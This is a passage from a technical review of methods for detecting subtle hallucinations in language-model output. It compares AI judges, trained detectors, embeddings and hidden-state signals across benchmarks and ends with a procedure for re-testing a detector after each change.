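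A model's knowledge can be a disadvantage in grounded checking. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) took correct news summaries and inserted true details that were absent from the article. For example, they changed "Belfast" to "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom". They added a false detail, such as "a city in America", to other summaries and left the rest unchanged.

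Detectors had to tell the three kinds of summary apart. GPT-4o, without retrieved evidence, averaged an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random answers. Combinations of an older trained detector and a fact-checking pipeline reached at most 0.39, although they could look up facts outside the article. Qi and colleagues identify the true additions as the main difficulty and attribute it to the models' own knowledge. Larger models were not consistently better. The detectors were tested on the same items, but not all had access to the same evidence, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

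### Why similarity and hidden states weaken near the truth

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A detector can compare an answer's list with the source's and flag the answer if the lists are far apart. This takes little compute and works well on answers about the wrong subject. But "Velotine helps within an hour" and "Velotine helps within a day" share a drug, an effect and most of their words, so their lists will probably be almost the same.

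In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set detection thresholds to catch about 95% of faulty answers, then counted how many correct answers were wrongly flagged. The main detector combined embedding similarity with an entailment model and a word-by-word comparison. It flagged no correct answers when the faulty ones were taken from other questions. On HaluEval, where the false answers are plausible, it flagged every correct answer. On 300 texts from RAGTruth, where the errors occurred naturally, it flagged 88% of the correct ones.

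Other methods did better than embeddings on HaluEval. A combination of two entailment models caught 93% of the false answers, with a false-alarm rate of 57%. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, caught 67%, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. The judge's stricter threshold doesn't explain its advantage over embeddings, which Sinha estimates would still have had a false-alarm rate of about 78% if they had also caught 67%.

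That estimate is worse than chance, which suggests a problem beyond subtlety. The true and false answers may also differ in length or style in a way that makes the false ones look closer to the source. The fine-tuned Mistral model separated the two almost perfectly, so the texts contained signals that similarity to the source didn't capture. Sinha describes HaluEval's errors as real, but GPT-3.5 wrote them on request, so RAGTruth provides better evidence that embeddings struggle with natural errors.

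Hidden-state measures face a related difficulty. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (a 2025 workshop paper, posted again in February 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ready-made answers to questions about multiplication, the dates of events, and how often a word appears in a list. The researchers created wrong answers by adding a number to the correct one, using larger numbers for more severe errors. They then calculated two statistics that measure how spread out the model's hidden states are, and a third that measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The table gives the best AUROC of the three.

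| Severity | Multiplication | Dates | Counting | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (smallest) | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Level 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Level 3 (largest) | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Detection gets worse as wrong answers get closer to the truth, but the subject affects it much more. When the researchers mixed the subjects, even the largest errors were hard to detect, because the statistics vary more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The same measures detected irrelevant answers well, with a best AUROC of 0.96 on the mixed set. The researchers also chose the best layer of the model for each result, so a detector with one fixed layer would probably do worse.

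They found a partial remedy by creating six nearby alternatives for each answer, adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 5, and measuring how far the original stood out from them. This raised the best AUROC on the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96 in the mixed set. The method suits numerical answers in a known position. In ordinary prose, a detector would first have to find each fact that might be wrong and generate suitable alternatives.

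### Choosing a detector

The table summarises the evidence on each type of error. The first word in each cell rates the evidence, not the detector. "Strong" means that a large controlled study or several studies support the finding, "weak" means that the evidence is small, old or indirect, and "absent" means that no study covered here tests that detector on that type of error. Embedding similarity has no column because Sinha's results don't separate these types.

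| Type of error | AI judge | Small trained detector | Claim pipeline | Internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name or relation | Strong: much better with a correct version alongside | Weak: may miss errors that reuse the source's words | Absent for single swaps | Absent |
| Changed number | Strong: catches most, but may reject fair rounding | Strong: very good on edits like those in training, poor on some others | Absent | Weak: worse for small errors, and varies by subject |
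| Omission | Strong: misses most | Weak: can suggest what is missing, but recall is unknown | Weak: must start from the source, and still misses most | Weak: can test for one chosen fact |
| Several hops | Weak: struggles to find the evidence | Weak: often overlooks a missing link | Weak: little gain, and splitting can lose the link | Absent |
| Partly supported claim | Strong: often disagrees with people about the middle label | Weak: behind GPT-4 on WiCE in 2024 | Weak: splitting helps some detectors | Absent |

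A small trained detector is a reasonable first choice for checking many short texts against available sources. MiniCheck cost over 400 times less than GPT-4 in 2024, although prices have changed since. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* gives other reasons for the renewed interest in small detectors, including that an AI judge's results are hard to reproduce and that a judge may favour its own writing. Users should first measure the false-alarm rate on correct texts from their own system, because FaithBench suggests that it can be very high.

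A frontier model is probably the safer choice for long sources, or for errors unlike those in a detector's training data. The main exception is number checking, where a small model trained on suitable edits can beat a frontier model, as Aarnes and Setty's Qwen3 beat GPT-5.4 Pro. Detecting omissions requires a method that starts from the source, whichever model does the checking.

When there is no source to check a text against, it is usually worth looking for one before choosing a detector. If none can be found, the best-supported option is a large model that has broad knowledge and is allowed to answer "uncertain". Internal signals cost less, and Belikova and Rykov note that some can work on a closed model's output if a separate open model reads the text. But uncertainty is a weak signal for "Ghost" errors, which a model repeats consistently. *When the Wrong Key Wins* describes comparison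 with outside evidence as the most direct way to catch a model's confident errors.

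## Ways to raise accuracy on subtle errors

Users of an existing detector can try several changes before replacing it. A change can raise scores on both gross and subtle errors, or it can help more with subtle errors and narrow the gap. Scores on gross errors often start near the maximum and have little room to rise, so any general improvement tends to shrink the gap in points.

### Supplying the source

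The first thing to try is giving the detector a source to check the answer against. For MedHallu, Pandit and colleagues ran every model twice, first with only the question and answer, then with the research passage the question was based on as well. The table gives F1 scores, with the two averages calculated from the models' individual scores.

| Detector | Easy, no passage | Easy, with passage | Hard, no passage | Hard, with passage | Gap, no passage | Gap, with passage |
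|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.947 | 0.625 | 0.811 | 0.219 | 0.136 |
| Nine other general models | 0.694 | 0.866 | 0.432 | 0.721 | 0.262 | 0.145 |
| Four medical models | 0.617 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.620 | 0.168 | 0.085 |

The gap shrank by more than a third in each row, but GPT-4o had less room to improve on easy answers. Its score on them could rise by at most 0.156, and it gained about two-thirds of that. On hard answers it gained half of a possible 0.375. Relative to the room for improvement, the passage helped slightly more with easy answers.

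GPT-4o got better at telling false answers from true ones. If half the answers were false, its F1 and precision imply that its recall rose from 75% to 87% while its false-alarm rate fell from 29% to 12%. GPT-4o mini's recall rose from 50% to 86%, while its false-alarm rate rose slightly, from 15% to 19%.

Some models made poor use of the passage. OpenBioLLM's overall F1 fell from 0.484 to 0.424. Qwen2.5-3B's F1 rose to 0.676, but its precision was 0.514, which means it still flagged nearly every answer.

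These gains are probably close to the most that providing a source can achieve. Each passage came from the paper the question was based on, whereas a user who has to look for a source may find a less relevant one. The hard tier also makes providing a source look more effective, because its items were selected using filter models that were not given the passages.

### Web search and longer reasoning

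A detector that isn't given a source can search for one or reason longer from memory. Qiu and colleagues tested both approaches on HaluCheck with five Qwen3 models of 8 to 235 billion parameters. They ran each model with its "thinking" mode off and on, and separately added web search results to the prompt.

On passages about real subjects, thinking helped the models locate and correct errors. Search improved detection, location and correction, reduced the number of "uncertain" answers, and generally helped more than thinking did. Qiu and colleagues did not break down either gain by tier, so the experiment can't show whether search or thinking narrowed the gap between tiers.

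Their examples suggest that search helped more because it can supply facts the model never learned. One passage claimed that a Samsung television service ran on webOS. With thinking on, the model identified webOS as LG's operating system and Tizen as Samsung's, and it flagged the error. Thinking was enough here because the model had already learned both facts. It can't recover a fact the model never learned, such as the catalogue number of a 1945 record, but a search might find it. Subtle factual errors often involve details of this kind, so search may well help more with them, though nobody has tested this on HaluCheck's tiers.

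Search helped weaker models most, but even with it, some of them scored below the best models without it. Qiu and colleagues point out that a weak model may fail to pick out the useful part of the search results.

On HaluCheck's passages about invented people and things, thinking also raised recall and reduced "uncertain" answers. These passages are all fabricated, so a model that simply flagged more passages would also have scored higher.

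Studies of how models answer questions give another reason for caution about longer reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers on one set of factual questions rose by more than 15% as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, while Grok-3 mini's rate fell. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes cases in which thinking led Qwen3 models to abandon a correct answer, often even though they knew the fact. These results are only indirect evidence that longer reasoning could harm a detector, because answering a question is a different task from checking a text.

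### Allowing "not sure"

A detector can also be allowed to skip doubtful cases. Pandit and colleagues tested this on MedHallu by adding a "not sure" option. With this option but without the research passage, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but GPT-4o judged only 34% of the answers.

The next table applies this to 100 answers, assuming that half of the answers GPT-4o judged were false. The last row is a hypothetical comparison in which GPT-4o judges all 100 answers and someone then discards 66 of its verdicts at random.

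| GPT-4o on 100 answers | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must decide | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| May answer "not sure" | 27 | 7 | 66 |
| Must decide, 66 verdicts discarded at random | 25 | 9 | 66 |

Letting GPT-4o leave answers undecided cut wrong verdicts from 27 to 7, but discarding as many verdicts at random would have cut them to 9. GPT-4o was therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to leave undecided.

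The new option can also shift a detector's threshold. GPT-4o mini's F1 rose from 0.607 to 0.666, but it still judged 98.4% of the answers, so declining doubtful cases can't explain much of the gain. Its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668. On the same assumption as before, its recall rose from 50% to 66% and its false-alarm rate from 15% to 33%, so its balanced accuracy stayed about the same.

A good source removes much of the need for a "not sure" option. With the research passage, GPT-4o judged 95% of the answers, and the option lowered its F1 from 0.877 to 0.849. Qwen2.5-14B judged 87%, and the option raised its F1 from 0.852 to 0.888.

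Pandit and colleagues don't report these results by tier. If a detector declined mostly hard items, those it still answered in the hard tier would be the easier ones. The accuracy gap between tiers would then shrink even if the detector were no better at finding subtle errors.

### Reporting coverage beside accuracy

Coverage is the share of texts on which a detector gives a verdict. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes coverage from accuracy on the texts a system answers, and warns that neither figure is enough alone. Results from a graded test should include both figures for every tier, with coverage given separately for faulty and correct texts.

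To compare two detectors fairly, a researcher can adjust their thresholds until both have the same coverage, then compare their error rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends this because, as in the table above, withholding answers at random also reduces the number of errors.

The reverse also works. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, fixed the error rate and measured coverage. Their AI judge decides whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct:

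1. The judge gives a verdict from memory. The system measures its uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts.
2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise it searches the web, and the judge tries again with the top three results.
4. If the uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the system accepts the new verdict. If not, it leaves the case for a person.

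The researchers set both thresholds on questions with known answers. To allow for chance, they required a cautious upper estimate of the error rate to stay within the limit. With a limit of 20%, for example, 30 wrong verdicts in 200 (15%) would only just pass.

With that limit, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of another Qwen3-8B's answers from memory on one set of questions, and 82% once it could search. But the limit is loose, and the share it could judge with search fell to 24% at a limit of 15% and to 2% at a limit of 10%. Search also made the judge more uncertain on 14–29% of items.

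A limit on the overall error rate doesn't guarantee high recall on subtle errors. If only one answer in ten is wrong, a judge that passes everything has an error rate of 10% and full coverage, but catches no errors. A researcher who cares about subtle errors needs to check the error rate separately on texts that contain them.

HaluCheck combines accuracy and coverage in one score by giving half a mark for "uncertain". A detector that always answers "uncertain" gets 50%, the same as one that guesses on a balanced set. The size of this mark affects the ranking. The table shows the scores on English passages with two other values for the "uncertain" mark.

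| Model | No mark for "uncertain" | Half a mark (as published) | 0.8 of a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.6% | 84.9% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.1% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.7% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.5% | 65.3% | 81.9% |

GPT-5 mini ranks last if an "uncertain" answer scores zero and second if it scores 0.8 of a mark, because it answered "uncertain" for 56% of the passages. Gemini 3 Flash beats Gemini 3.1 Pro only if "uncertain" scores less than about 0.3. An "uncertain" answer should score nearly as much as a correct verdict if a person can easily check every doubtful case, but little if nobody will check.

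Giving half credit for "uncertain" answers can also make a cautious model look inaccurate. On the English passages about invented subjects, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" 93% of the time and scored 53.4%, while Qwen3-8B almost always gave a definite answer and scored 95.9%. But Qwen3-8B scored only 53.8% on passages about real subjects, so its high score on the invented ones may come mostly from a tendency to flag passages.

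### Showing the judge labelled examples

An AI judge may do better if it can see how people have labelled similar errors. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) built FaithJudge on this idea in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They used FaithBench, where each article has summaries by ten models. To assess one summary, FaithJudge receives the other nine with annotators' notes on which words lack support, what the article says about them, and how serious each problem is.

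The table compares balanced accuracy with the best result that each model achieved under three ordinary prompts. It leaves out summaries with borderline labels.

| Judge | Best without examples | With nine labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
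| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

With the examples, o3-mini caught 81% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the correct ones, up from about 44% and 6%, the rates implied by its earlier scores. It flagged summaries more readily, but it also got better at distinguishing faulty summaries from correct ones, with d′ rising from about 1.4 to 2.0.

FaithJudge also seems to have narrowed the gap between hard and ordinary summaries. In a second comparison, which included the borderline cases, o3-mini's balanced accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6% on FaithBench and from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries from RAGTruth, so the gap fell from 15 points to 7. The labelled examples removed 36% of the errors on FaithBench but only 23% on RAGTruth, so RAGTruth's higher starting accuracy doesn't explain its smaller gain. But FaithBench's items are hard because detectors disagreed about them, which is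 only a rough guide to subtlety. The judge also had nine labelled examples on FaithBench and only five on RAGTruth.

The main limitation is that the examples must concern the same article as the text being judged. Different models may make the same mistake about an article, and the judge can then copy the annotators' verdict. The method suits a company that tests every new model on one fixed set of articles, but it doesn't help with a document that nobody has annotated.

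General examples have less predictable effects. *InFi-Check* tested models with and without one worked example. On the FRANK summaries, balanced accuracy rose from 67% to 77% for DeepSeek-V3.2, fell from 66% to 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and changed by about a point or less for GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5. On InFi-Check's own test set, the example raised GPT-4o's accuracy on wrong references from 50% to 75% but lowered it on wrong people and things from 76% to 62%. That drop could be due to chance, since the test set has only 21 claims with wrong people and things.

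### Training on synthetic errors

Training takes the most work, and its gains are the least likely to carry over to other texts. For example, the Qwen3 models that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned improved on HaluCheck but got worse on outside English texts and agent logs, even though each training set had 2,500 faulty and 2,500 correct texts.

The outside test in English was also synthetic. The researchers took questions from HaluEval and had a language model write new false answers. The models had therefore learned something about HaluCheck's errors that didn't apply even to another set of planted errors. Qiu and colleagues suspect the cause is that the two sets differ in their types of error and in the complexity of the surrounding text.

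When detectors are trained on planted errors, the model that plants them may matter less than the instructions it follows. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B planted in peer reviews, then tested them on errors that a Mistral and a Llama model planted by the same rules. It reports that F1 on the basic task of detecting an error changed by an average of only 0.01 to 0.02. Testing a detector on errors from a new model but with the same list of error types can therefore make the detector look more general than it is.

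Training on human labels has a similar limit. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) compared how well detectors locate unsupported words in six writing tasks. One detector was a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's human labels, which cover the first two tasks in this table. F1 depends on how common errors are, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Detector | Answers from a source | Business descriptions | Answers without a source | Biographies | Translations |
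|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.654 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.398 |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 0.603 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.525 | 0.435 |

The trained model was well ahead on its own tasks but behind on the other three. Another detector, PsiloQA, did well on data with many errors but scored below 0.1 on the first two tasks, where errors are rare, because it flagged too much. Detectors that read a model's internal signals may transfer even less well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found them no better than chance on data unlike their training set.

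Training on one type of error therefore risks improving detection of that type alone, or even making detection of others worse. In Aarnes and Setty's work on altered numbers, the trained models beat a frontier model on familiar edits but did badly on small discrepancies of another kind. A safer training set would mix several types of error with harmless edits and some natural errors. *HAD* (2025) describes detectors that were trained on 11 types of synthetic error and also did well on outside tests, but it warns that synthetic errors can't capture the full variety of natural ones.

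Training on easier examples first may also help. Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching with Lies*, trained small Llama models on false answers from MedHallu and HaluEval, starting with those that were easiest for MiniCheck to reject. (These models are also called HaluCheck but are unrelated to Qiu and colleagues' test.) The 3-billion-parameter model's F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.499 to 0.759, and its accuracy from 57% to 78%. On three other datasets, accuracy rose by only 2.5 to 6.4 points, to between 57% and 63%. The 1-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.664 on MedHallu with an accuracy of 53%, about what it would get by flagging every answer.

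Other options are splitting claims into parts and listing a source's facts to find omissions, each of which suits one kind of error. None of the training studies here reports its gains by tier of subtlety, so whether training narrows the accuracy gap between obvious and subtle errors remains largely untested. Aarnes and Setty come closest to testing this by reporting results by size of change, but whether the gap narrows or widens in their results depends on how the gain is measured.

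### Re-testing after each change

Higher recall on subtle errors can be misleading if nobody also measures false alarms on correct texts. *HalluPeer*'s trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 natural errors in a set of 1,161 peer reviews, but its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, that is about 250 false alarms for 20 real errors.

The next table gives an invented example. A detector starts with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and its owner tries two changes separately.

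| | Gross recall | Subtle recall | False-alarm rate | Gross recall minus false alarms | Subtle recall minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 60% | 10% | 70 | 50 |
| Change A | 90% | 80% | 30% | 60 | 50 |
| Change B | 90% | 75% | 10% | 80 | 65 |

Change A halves the gap in recall between gross and subtle errors and catches the largest number of subtle errors, but only because the detector flags more texts of every kind, including correct ones. The detector becomes worse at telling gross errors from correct texts and no better at telling subtle errors from them. Change B does improve the detector, although it narrows the recall gap by only five points.

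The following procedure would reveal the difference:

1. Before changing anything, set aside a test set with a gross error and a subtle error planted in separate copies of each source text. Add the correct version and a copy with a harmless edit. Keep all of these out of prompts and training data.
2. Run the current detector. For each tier, record recall, the false-alarm rate and coverage.
3. Make one change and run the detector again on the same texts. If it gives scores, reset the threshold so that the false-alarm rate is the same as before. If it gives only verdicts, compare recall minus the false-alarm rate.
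4. Work out how much each tier improved, then how much the gap changed. The change in the gap combines four measured recalls, so it is very uncertain in a small test. With 100 unrelated texts behind each recall, its margin of error is about 17 points. Using the same texts throughout usually reduces this.
5. Repeat the test on natural errors and on at least one type of error that the change did not target.
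6. Run the whole test again when the model's provider updates it. A detector that searches the web also needs occasional checks, because its evidence changes. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches after about three months, many of the pages were different, but the error rate stayed within the limit and coverage moved by no more than six points.
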